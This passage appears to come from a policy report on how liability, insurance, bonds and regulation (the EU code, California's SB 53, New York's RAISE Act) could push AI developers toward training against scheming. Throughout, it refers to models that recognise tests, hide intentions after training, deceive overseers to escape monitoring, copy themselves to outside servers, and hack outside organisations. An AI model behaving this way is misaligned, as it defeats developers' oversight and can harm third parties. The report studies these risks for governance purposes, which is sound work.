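Now suppose the developer can lose at most $50 billion, because a larger judgment would bankrupt it and the victims could not collect the rest. The practice saves the developer only 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million a year. Even with a perfect legal system and full knowledge of the risk, it would lose $150 million a year by adopting the practice, so it declines.

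A company is judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay the damages it could owe. If a costly training practice against scheming would pay for itself only when a developer has at least $200 billion at stake, liability alone gives a developer with less to lose no financial reason to adopt it. A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy insurance, since most of the cover would be for losses it would never have to pay. This is the usual argument for making liability insurance compulsory.

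### When insurers have made an industry safer

Insurance can make people less careful, because someone else will pay for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can counteract it by inspecting their customers, charging the riskier ones more and refusing to cover the worst. Trout studies when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, so that an industry does less harm with insurance than without it.

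Most of the insurance successes Trout collects involve rare, very large accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers. Studies of environmental insurance found that cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks tended to reduce the damage, while cover for small, frequent pollution had little benefit or made it worse. Customers already push companies to fix the faults that bother them, which leaves less for an insurer to improve. A scheming model could cause the kind of accident where insurers have done best. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

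The insurer matters too. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts its premiums based on what it finds. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of an insurer's attention. Mutual insurers, which are owned by their customers, have the best record.

Cyber insurance is the main cautionary example. The academics Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover, and had required little security from their customers. After an attack, some insurers provided lawyers who kept the investigators' findings out of writing, so that nobody could use them as evidence of negligence. This reduced what insurers had to pay but made the next attack harder to prevent. Trout accepts much of this criticism, and argues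 that strict liability would help because it leaves lawyers less to argue about.

### What holds frontier developers back

Trout had argued that the main problem with frontier developers was that they were judgment-proof. The 2025 study surprised Trout and changed that view. It found that a $20 billion judgment would be very unlikely to bankrupt Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Such a judgment could plausibly have bankrupted many of the start-ups at the time, but some of them have since become far richer.

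This is consistent with the example of the $1 trillion loss, because the two use different measures. Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most that private insurers could cover for one company. Suppose they sold that much cover to the developer in the example, on top of the $50 billion it could pay itself, and priced it perfectly. The practice would reduce the premium by 0.1% of $20 billion, or $20 million a year, bringing the developer's total saving to $70 million, which is still too little for it to adopt the practice. Being judgment-proof can therefore be a large part of why a developer turns down a worthwhile practice, and insurance can do little to change that.

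The example also doesn't apply to the largest companies. A company with $500 billion to lose would save $500 million a year and should adopt the practice on financial grounds alone. If it doesn't, there must be another reason, and Trout suggests several.

AI companies expect the market's leaders to gain enormous power, so they race for the lead and favour research that makes the next model more capable. Safety research is also expensive to start and easy for rivals to copy. If one developer paid to work out how to tell whether anti-scheming training had really succeeded, its competitors could learn the method from the paper. All of them would suffer if one caused an accident that set the AI industry back for decades, as Three Mile Island did to American nuclear power in 1979, but each would prefer that the others paid to prevent it. The company most willing to race ahead is probably also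 the one that most underestimates the danger.

An insurer is less exposed to these pressures. It doesn't have to choose between safety and a better model, and if it covers the whole industry, it benefits from safety research whichever company uses the results.

The argument is persuasive, but most of it comes from economic theory and comparisons with other industries. The direct evidence about AI is thinner and includes press reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Trout does not estimate how large any of the effects are. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, but AIUC did not fund the study and Trout finished the research before joining.

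### Pricing what nobody can measure

Insurers can sometimes price a risk with very little data. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that by the 1970s nuclear insurers expected one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000 years.

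Scheming is harder for insurers to assess than the risk of a nuclear accident. Nuclear insurers could list the pumps and valves that might fail, and inspect them. An insurer that tested a frontier model for scheming could not rule out that the model had recognised the test, and often the insurer couldn't test the model at all. A June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which CSIS cites, found that restricted releases and outdated benchmarks had left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

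Insurers would probably fall back on setting premiums by things they can see, such as a developer's size, the number of its users and the industries they work in. Trout argues that even these crude premiums would help, because a company would pay more as it deployed its models more widely, which might slow the race a little. But a premium based on size is the same whether or not the developer lets graders read the chain of thought, so it gives the developer a reason to deploy less widely but no reason to train differently.

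An insurer can also require a practice as a condition of cover without knowing exactly how much it helps. Cyber insurers did this with multi-factor authentication, which requires users to give a second proof of identity besides a password. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that had no automatic check on what its graders receive. This approach would work best for cheaper practices, because to require one that costs $200 million a year, the insurer would need good evidence that it works or a customer that couldn't get cover elsewhere.

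### What insurers were selling in 2026

For most businesses, the main change in 2026 was that insurers were preparing to cover less. Many older policies don't mention AI, so they may unintentionally cover losses it causes, which the industry calls silent cover. On 1 January, American insurers gained access to a standard clause that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. More than 60 insurance groups filed to use such exclusions, and state regulators approved over 80% of the requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim over the "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose cover for a claim that only alleged it had used AI.

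AIG obtained permission but said it had no current plans to use it. Two leading scholars of insurance law, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May that insurers were already paying some AI claims under existing policies and that a specialised market would develop, as one did for cyber attacks. CSIS is more pessimistic and recommends that governments license independent bodies to verify AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, sponsored the CSIS paper.

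Developers can't buy nearly enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in coverage for new AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single copyright case. If OpenAI's policy covered the $1 trillion disaster in the example, halving the risk would reduce the insurer's expected payout by 0.1% of $300 million, or $300,000 a year, while the practice costs $200 million.

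Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive knows more about the developer's training than any outside insurer could, but because it isn't independent, it would be unlikely to require the parent to do anything it didn't want to do.

AIUC is the clearest example of an insurer that sets conditions for cover. A company needs a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents, and outside evaluators test its agents every quarter. When AIUC launched in July 2025, its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that "insurance & standards go hand-in-hand". AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover per customer. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became its first publicly named policyholder in February 2026.

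These conditions appear to be about how a company uses AI. Neither Fortune nor CSIS mentions a requirement in AIUC-1 about how a developer trained the underlying model. Many businesses that sell agents build them on another company's model and couldn't say how it was trained even if asked.

AIUC's advice to other insurers has the same emphasis. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers ask about a system's safeguards and how the customer manages AI, have experts attack the system, and use its test scores to set the premium. Its 37 authors include employees of AIUC, the insurers QBE and Generali, and the broker Aon, all of which stand to gain from a larger market. One author works at OpenAI and another at Anthropic.

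Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude losses that result from a failure at the company supplying the model. Three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments, so one flaw could lead to thousands of claims at once. The exclusion would help insurers stay solvent, but it would also mean that their policies did not cover the damage if a widely used model turned out to be scheming.

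Four proposals try to deal with losses too large for this market.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in a 2024 paper that courts should use smaller accidents to make developers pay for the catastrophes they risk. If a model caused limited harm but could easily have caused much more, the developer would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages reflecting the larger disaster that might have happened. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement. He doesn't work for an insurer, but he co-wrote the AIUC report with 36 others.

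In the example, the developer escapes $950 billion of a $1 trillion loss. At a 0.2% yearly chance, that is an expected $1.9 billion a year. If near misses are a hundred times as common as catastrophes, the developer has a 20% chance of one each year, and punitive damages of $9.5 billion per near miss would make up the difference. Suppose the practice halves the chance of both. It would then save the developer $950 million a year in punitive damages on top of the original $50 million. The total of $1 billion equals the benefit to society, so the developer adopts the practice.

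Liability is especially useful for training choices that nobody can yet evaluate, because the court doesn't need to know which practices work. The developer, which knows the most about its own models, has to make its best guess and pay if it is wrong.

The court needs to know how often a near miss turns into a catastrophe. If the true figure is one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the right award is about $950 million. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, so a near miss that did $10 million of harm would normally bring no more than $90 million in punitive damages.

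Scheming raises a more specific problem, because the developer pays only for near misses that someone notices. If training taught a model to hide its intentions, as in Baker and colleagues' experiment, the developer might face fewer lawsuits while its real risk stayed the same or grew. Punitive damages would therefore work better alongside a duty to keep records and report incidents.

### Catastrophe bonds

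Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) suggests that AI developers do the same. Investors would put money into a separate fund, and the developer would pay them a high yearly return for leaving it there. If a defined AI disaster occurred, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money.

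Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of the fund in an average year. Because the risk is so uncertain, they would want to be paid 10% to 14% a year, which covers the 2% and adds four to six times as much. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million.

Each developer's payment would depend partly on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score for its safety practices. In principle, the index could reward a training choice directly, but the reward would be small because a developer that pays $10 million a year can't save more than that. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even then, each of the five would pay at most $140 million, so waiving the whole payment would not cover the $200 million practice.

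The index would also draw on work by evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, but combining several uncertain measurements into one score would not make them more informative. The index could more safely score developers on things an auditor can confirm, such as whether they publish their training practices and let inspectors in.

Insurance also needs a definition of the disaster that triggers payment. Payment could depend on a court's award of damages, which is accurate but slow, or on a measurable event, such as an AI gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources, though the event might not match the harm. A third option is to pay out when losses across the whole industry pass a threshold. This avoids arguments about whose model was responsible, but ignoring responsibility also gives each developer less reason to be careful.

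### A federal backstop

In 1957 private insurers would not cover nuclear power on terms that plant operators could afford, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Today each operator buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes to a second layer of coverage worth more than $10 billion. The Act limits the industry's liability to roughly the sum of the two layers, and Congress would decide what to do about any further losses.

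The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance for AI developers, modeled on the nuclear industry's. Trout and colleagues outline a version with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, and CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar scheme.

A backstop would pay victims more reliably, but it could weaken the incentive to train carefully. Suppose five developers share a $20 billion pool equally and the law caps their liability as it does for nuclear operators. The most the developer in the example can lose falls from $50 billion to $4.5 billion, which is its $500 million private layer plus its $4 billion share of the pool. Halving the risk now saves it $4.5 million a year in expected losses instead of $50 million. Its four rivals save $4 million each, so together they have more reason than the developer to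 want the practice adopted.

In theory, this would lead the rivals to monitor one another, but in the nuclear industry it apparently wasn't enough. Congress added the shared layer in 1975, but operators set up an effective system for policing themselves only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

CSIS also warns that the nuclear template fits AI poorly. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors in known places under one regulator, whereas a faulty model could do damage inside thousands of unconnected businesses. Congress would have to define precisely what counts as an AI catastrophe. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether a $1.4 billion claim fell under an exclusion for acts of war.

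### A mutual owned by the developers

Trout would prefer that the leading developers insure one another. The government would require a few of them to carry at least $2 billion of coverage for named catastrophes, and would not accept coverage from captive insurers. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million, so the developers would have to form a mutual insurer. If they did not, the government could force insurers to create a joint pool, which would probably charge more.

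Premiums would be high. For policies of a few hundred million dollars, insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout each year. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, whereas a 0.2% risk of a total loss would justify only $4 million. Most of the difference is a charge for uncertainty and for other kinds of disaster. Good evidence that a practice worked could therefore save a developer much more than the reduction in expected losses. If that evidence halved the premium, the developer would save $100 million, which is half of what the practice costs in the example.

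A mutual insurer has two better ways to promote a practice whose effect is unknown. It can fund research to measure the effect, such as repeating the anti-scheming training on a current model, and split the cost among companies that would otherwise wait for one another to pay. It can also require the practice for membership. If the law required insurance and no other insurer offered it, a developer that refused could not legally operate.

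This would give the members a lot of power over one another, and they might use it to agree on conditions that cost them little. Trout warns that where victims have to prove negligence, an insurer that covers a whole industry may resist higher standards, because they make its customers easier to sue. Antitrust law may be less of an obstacle than for other agreements among developers, because American insurers are exempt from much of it. They are still subject to the ban on boycotts, so the mutual couldn't shut out a competitor without good reason.

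The nuclear industry's version shows what would be needed. A plant owner that wants property insurance from the industry's mutual insurer has to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and reports on them to other plant owners. Its findings also affect premiums. Peer pressure is usually enough, but the institute once forced out a plant owner's chief executive by passing damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can revoke an operator's licence.

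## Regulation: the EU code of practice and American state and federal rules

A law can bind developers that would never sign a pledge or bid for a government contract. How well it addresses scheming depends on what it requires. The laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 contain three kinds of rules. Disclosure rules require developers to report what they do, such as whether their graders see the chain of thought. Acceptable-risk rules require them to show that a model is safe enough, by whatever means they choose. Method rules require or forbid particular ways of building models, for example by banning recurrent depth.

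A developer can comply with a disclosure rule while doing something reckless, as long as it discloses what it did. An acceptable-risk rule requires more, but somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable and whether the evidence is good enough, which is hard when a model may recognise the tests. Compliance is easiest to check when a rule prescribes a training method, but legislators then have to pick the method, and researchers haven't settled which methods work.

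### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The EU's AI Act is binding. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable ones, to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for these providers.

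Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that a company can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following it. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance in another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's, and the Commission warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The code is therefore a standard of comparison even for companies that reject it. A signatory can withdraw at any time, though the Act still applies to it afterwards.

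The signatories listed in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

### What the code requires on reasoning and training

Every signatory to the code must assess four risks, including loss of control, which the code describes as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code lists deception and power-seeking among the causes. Its definition of deception includes a model noticing a test and deliberately underperforming, so the code covers scheming without using the word.

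The developer's main duty is to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Several provisions on the report, and on the work behind it, concern reasoning or training:

- **Architecture and training (Measure 7.1).** The report gives "a high-level description of the model's architecture" and explains "how the model has been developed, including its training method and data". The AI Office can ask for a detailed account of the architecture.
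- **Side effects of safety training (Measure 7.3).** The developer describes the limits of its safeguards, for example if training on bad behaviour "makes identifying future instances of such behaviour more difficult".
- **Changes that affect risk (Measure 7.5).** Examples include "novel architectures that materially improve the state of the art" in efficiency or capability, and a case where "the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans".
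- **Safeguards (Measure 5.1).** The examples include filtering out training data that might lead to "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces", and techniques for "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning".
- **Access for evaluators (Measure 3.5 and Appendix 3.4).** Independent evaluators receive chains of thought where these exist. Those who test a model before release should also get relevant training data where appropriate, and at least 20 business days for most evaluations, twice as long as Anthropic gave one evaluator with its models' reasoning.

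None of this requires developers to use a particular method. The two safeguards are examples, and a developer can ignore both if it reduces the risk in some other way. It may let graders read the chain of thought, or it may build a model with recurrent depth, but in either case it should describe the effects.

Under the code's acceptable-risk rule, Measure 4.2, a signatory will continue to develop, sell or use a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable". The developer judges this itself, using its own criteria, and must add a safety margin and justify the result to the AI Office. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the office is enforcing definitions it has little power over, and that companies need not disclose choices such as when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public classification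 of these choices, which would expose them without dictating them.

A signatory to the EU code can weaken its safety framework, but it has to explain the change to the AI Office and keep the framework "at least state-of-the-art". The code's glossary defines best practice as what providers of the most advanced models accept as working best, and the state of the art as going beyond that. This gives an industry norm some legal force. If most frontier developers did not show graders their models' reasoning, a company that did would struggle to call its framework state of the art.

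The norm is currently weak. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' commitments to treat the risks they find. A framework combining the best commitment any company made on each point would have scored 54%, while the median company scored 21%. Some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification.

### Applying the code to Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a month after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, and owed the office a full Model Report by launch day. The AI Office can give a company acting in good faith 15 more business days, but only if the company immediately sends an interim report that includes its reasons for going ahead and the changes that affect risk. So even with the extension, a company can't delay reporting that a model's chain of thought has become less readable.

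OpenAI also had to describe Astra's architecture, at least in outline. The AI Office may therefore have had an official account of a design that the public knew only from a leak. The code requires a public summary only where needed to assess or reduce the risk, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information from that summary.

Astra doesn't quite match the code's example. Its written reasoning was mostly legible, but there was less of it, and the model could do more without it. The underlying duty covers anything relevant to whether safeguards still work, and the code tells signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose. A company that wanted to say as little as possible would therefore have a poor argument for leaving this out on the grounds that legibility had not fallen.

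The AI Office would have to dispute the developer's own finding that the risk was acceptable to stop a model like Astra. OpenAI's promise not to let monitorability fall "beyond a limit" could help it do so. The code requires measurable risk tiers for loss of control, and these can include measures other than capability, so the AI Office could press OpenAI to state its limit as a number.

### The first months of enforcement

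Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and impose fines. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also lets the Commission restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn.

The fines are large but would not always be enough to make a developer comply. In the earlier example, giving up recurrent depth cost a developer with $14 billion in revenue about $1.4 billion a year. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $420 million, so if the EU banned recurrent depth, the developer would save money by breaking the ban and paying the fine every year. Withdrawal from the European market is a bigger threat. If Europe supplied a fifth of the developer's revenue at a 50% profit margin, a year without European sales would cost it $1.4 billion in profit.

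The AI Office is small for this work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 staff, subject to the 2027 budget. The advocacy group SaferAI wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and to examine loss of control without waiting for a visible accident.

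The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests about incidents in which their agents had hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats these cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who thinks it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as a product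 in service. A Commission official replied that the EU would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once an escaped model affects the EU market. As of mid-October, the AI Office had announced no finding against either company.

The dispute matters for scheming because developers choose how to train a model before it reaches the market. If Scannell is right, the AI Office can ask a developer how it trained a model already on the market, but cannot regulate the training while it happens. The code's signatories have promised to manage risk throughout development, which may be more than the Act requires, and a company that did not want to do this could withdraw its signature.

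### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The governor's office called it the first law of its kind in the United States (Morrison Foerster, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Almost the same group |
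| What the public sees | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same as in California |
| Highest penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Can a company weaken its own framework? | Yes, if it explains the change to the AI Office and stays state of the art | Yes, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms |

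SB 53 is mainly a disclosure rule, but it also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. According to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack, a framework must cover the developer's internal use of its models, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Developers send summaries of these internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence, according to CalMatters. California's law therefore covers the internal use of models before they are on sale, a stage at which the EU's authority is disputed.

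The law also comes close to defining scheming. According to ZwillGen, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours in some cases. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But a developer can report only the deception it notices, so one whose models have become harder to monitor may have less to report.

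Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because the law gives companies flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures. That flexibility also makes specific commitments riskier than vague ones. A company that writes "no grader sees the chain of thought" into its framework risks a penalty if an accident like those of 2026 happens again, but it would risk almost nothing by promising only "appropriate training practices".

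Vague wording has already caused one dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards did not apply to that model.

A company can also leave promises out of the document that the law enforces. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so removing the scaling policy's promise to pause may not have changed anything California could enforce. Even where the law applies, a $1 million penalty is about 0.007% of $14 billion.

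New York nearly went further by setting a limit on acceptable risk. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban, cut the penalties and brought the text close to California's. The final law still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, and adds an office to oversee them.

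Neither state law is entirely secure, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Washington: discretion without a published standard

An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the federal government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

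The American government has thus kept frontier models off the market for almost three weeks, which no voluntary norm has done. If officials use their early access to decide whether a model is safe enough, they are in effect applying an acceptable-risk rule. But developers can adapt their training only to a standard they know. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration was still withholding information on the framework in early November. A company might spend heavily on keeping its models' reasoning readable without knowing whether that would count in its favour.

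Congress has not filled the gap. A bill for mandatory reviews stalled in the Senate on 29 September, the day six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord. Under another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, licensed outside bodies would assess the largest developers. Under the text published by Rep. Trahan's office, they would judge whether a company's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate for "achieving acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This acceptable-risk rule would be applied by an outside judge, which the EU code lacks.

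Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also outlaw systems with any trait on a list of "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that this would cover systems already in use.

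A ban on traits comes closest to a rule on training methods, but it doesn't specify how developers must train a system. If the ability to deceive overseers made a model illegal, a company would have a reason not to test for it, and a model that hid the ability would pass. The bill has not become law and will lapse if it isn't passed before this Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. In early December Sanders again urged the Senate to support a pause and a ban.

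### What a mandate adds, and where it stops

As of early December 2026, no rule in force in the EU or the United States required frontier developers to adopt or avoid any of the training practices proposed against scheming. A legal requirement would bind even developers that would refuse to join a voluntary agreement. If it raised every developer's computing costs by 20%, they could pass some of the increase on to customers without losing them to a rival that had avoided the expense.

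The main objection to writing a specific method into law is that the method can become outdated before the law changes. A 2025 statute banning all training on the chain of thought would have prohibited Bakker and Anwar's method a year later, and one requiring models to have a chain of thought would have allowed Astra. The EU code is easier to revise than a statute, and the AI Office has to review it at least every two years, but signatories have to agree to each new version.

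These objections are weaker against a disclosure rule. A regulator could require developers to report what their graders receive and let inspectors check samples, and the rule would remain useful whichever training method turned out best. Disclosure would probably be enough to deal with accidental grading, which is cheap to fix, but it would do little about a design that saves a company $1.4 billion a year. To change such a design, a government would need either a method rule or an acceptable-risk rule with a judge the developer doesn't control.

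Borders limit both European and American rules. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model, and few developers would train a second frontier model just for Europe. A strict European rule might therefore change the models developers release elsewhere, or developers might keep their models out of Europe. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty. The EU's access to a leading model has also come late, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Enforcement also causes diplomatic friction. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies.

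Open-weight models are harder still to control. If a European rule on training methods forbade the way DeepSeek trained R1, the AI Office could order a model trained that way off the market, but it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

Britain and China both addressed the problem in November 2026. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, sets out Andy Burnham's call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill. That order makes sense if national rules mainly push development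 to other countries, but it leaves Britain without a binding rule of its own during the talks.

China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Those standards could cover training, which the American state laws leave to developers. In the same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints.

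These statements weaken the argument that Western rules would only give the lead to Chinese developers who face none, but they don't yet refute it, because neither government has committed to a particular limit on training or to letting foreign inspectors check compliance. An American developer deciding whether to give up recurrent depth would still be unable to find out whether Alibaba had done the same.

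## Memory-safe software as a precedent

Software companies have faced a similar choice between safety and cost for about thirty years, mostly without a law to decide it for them. They could pay to prevent memory errors, which cause many of the most dangerous security flaws, or fix the flaws one at a time after release, as nearly all of them did. Since about 2019 a few large companies, above all Google, have moved towards prevention and published the cost and the results, which provide unusually good evidence of how an expensive engineering practice spreads.

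### Reading past the end of a list

A program stores a list in one stretch of memory, with unrelated data next to it. Suppose a list holds ten prices and a faulty program tries to read the twelfth. In Java or Python, the program stops with an error. In C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems and browsers, nothing normally checks for this mistake, so the program reads whatever lies beyond the end of the list, which might be part of somebody's password. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 worked this way. An attacker sent a web server a short message, overstated its length and asked for it back, and the server returned up to 64 kilobytes of its memory. Writing past the end of a list can be worse, because an attacker may be able to overwrite the data that controls what the program does next.

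One remedy is for the program to check each access as it runs, comparing the requested position with the length of the list and stopping if the position is too high. These comparisons slow the program down and don't catch every memory error. For example, a program can keep using memory after giving it back, when another part of the program may have filled it with something else. Checking for this error slows the program more. In *Memory Safety at Scale*, a talk about Google's experience, Rebert (2026) called this the remaining gap and quoted an estimate that Fil-C, a version of C with fuller checks, needs "between 1x and 4x as many" processor cycles.

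The alternative is a memory-safe language such as Rust, which adds the length checks automatically. Its compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, also rejects code that might use memory after giving it back. Rust programs can run about as fast as C++ programs, so most of the cost comes from switching languages. The company has to retrain its programmers and either rewrite its old code or make it work with the new code.

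### Decades of partial remedies

In November 1996 the magazine Phrack published "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", in which a hacker known as Aleph One explained how to exploit memory errors. Languages that prevented these errors already existed, yet Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) reports that for more than a decade memory errors had consistently caused over 65% of vulnerabilities across the industry.

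In the meantime, companies first repaired flaws after someone had found them, then added defences that made flaws harder to exploit, and later built tools to search for flaws before release (Google, 2024). One such tool, a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it crash. All of this helped, but programmers kept adding new errors, so the companies had to repeat the work every year. Google (2025) said in a presentation that bug-finding tools had shown it the size of the problem but were "not enough to move the needle" for roughly a billion lines of C++.

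A codebase of that size also explains much of the delay. If a programmer could rewrite 100 lines a day (an invented figure), 10,000 programmers would need 1,000 working days, or more than four years, to replace a billion lines, and would produce nothing new in that time. In a white paper, Google concluded that the move to memory-safe languages would have to be gradual.

### Starting with new code

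Around 2019, Google's Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. Focusing on new code made sense because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, as people gradually find and fix the flaws in older code.

If flaws disappear at a steady rate and last λ years on average, the share that remains after t years is e^(−t/λ). Google's simulation used an average of 2.5 years, which is typical of its own projects. At that rate, five-year-old code has e^(−2), or about 14%, as many flaws per line as new code. With the longer lifetimes found in a 2022 study of open-source software, the share is a bit less than a third. A company that stops adding memory errors can therefore expect the total number in its code to fall quickly, even if most of that code is still in C++.

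Android's results fit this prediction.

| Year | Share of Android vulnerabilities due to memory errors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2022 | 35% | 85 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36 (projected from 27 by September) |
| 2025 | Below 20% | Not published with the share |

LWN's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13 (Google security blog)* noted that memory errors caused less than half of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2022. The percentages slightly overstate the programme's success. Android's security bulletins still listed about 20 vulnerabilities a month in 2022, much as they had for four years, so reports of other kinds of flaw had risen as memory errors fell. But the other kinds are usually less serious, since memory errors caused just over a third of the vulnerabilities in 2022 and 86% of those with the highest severity rating.

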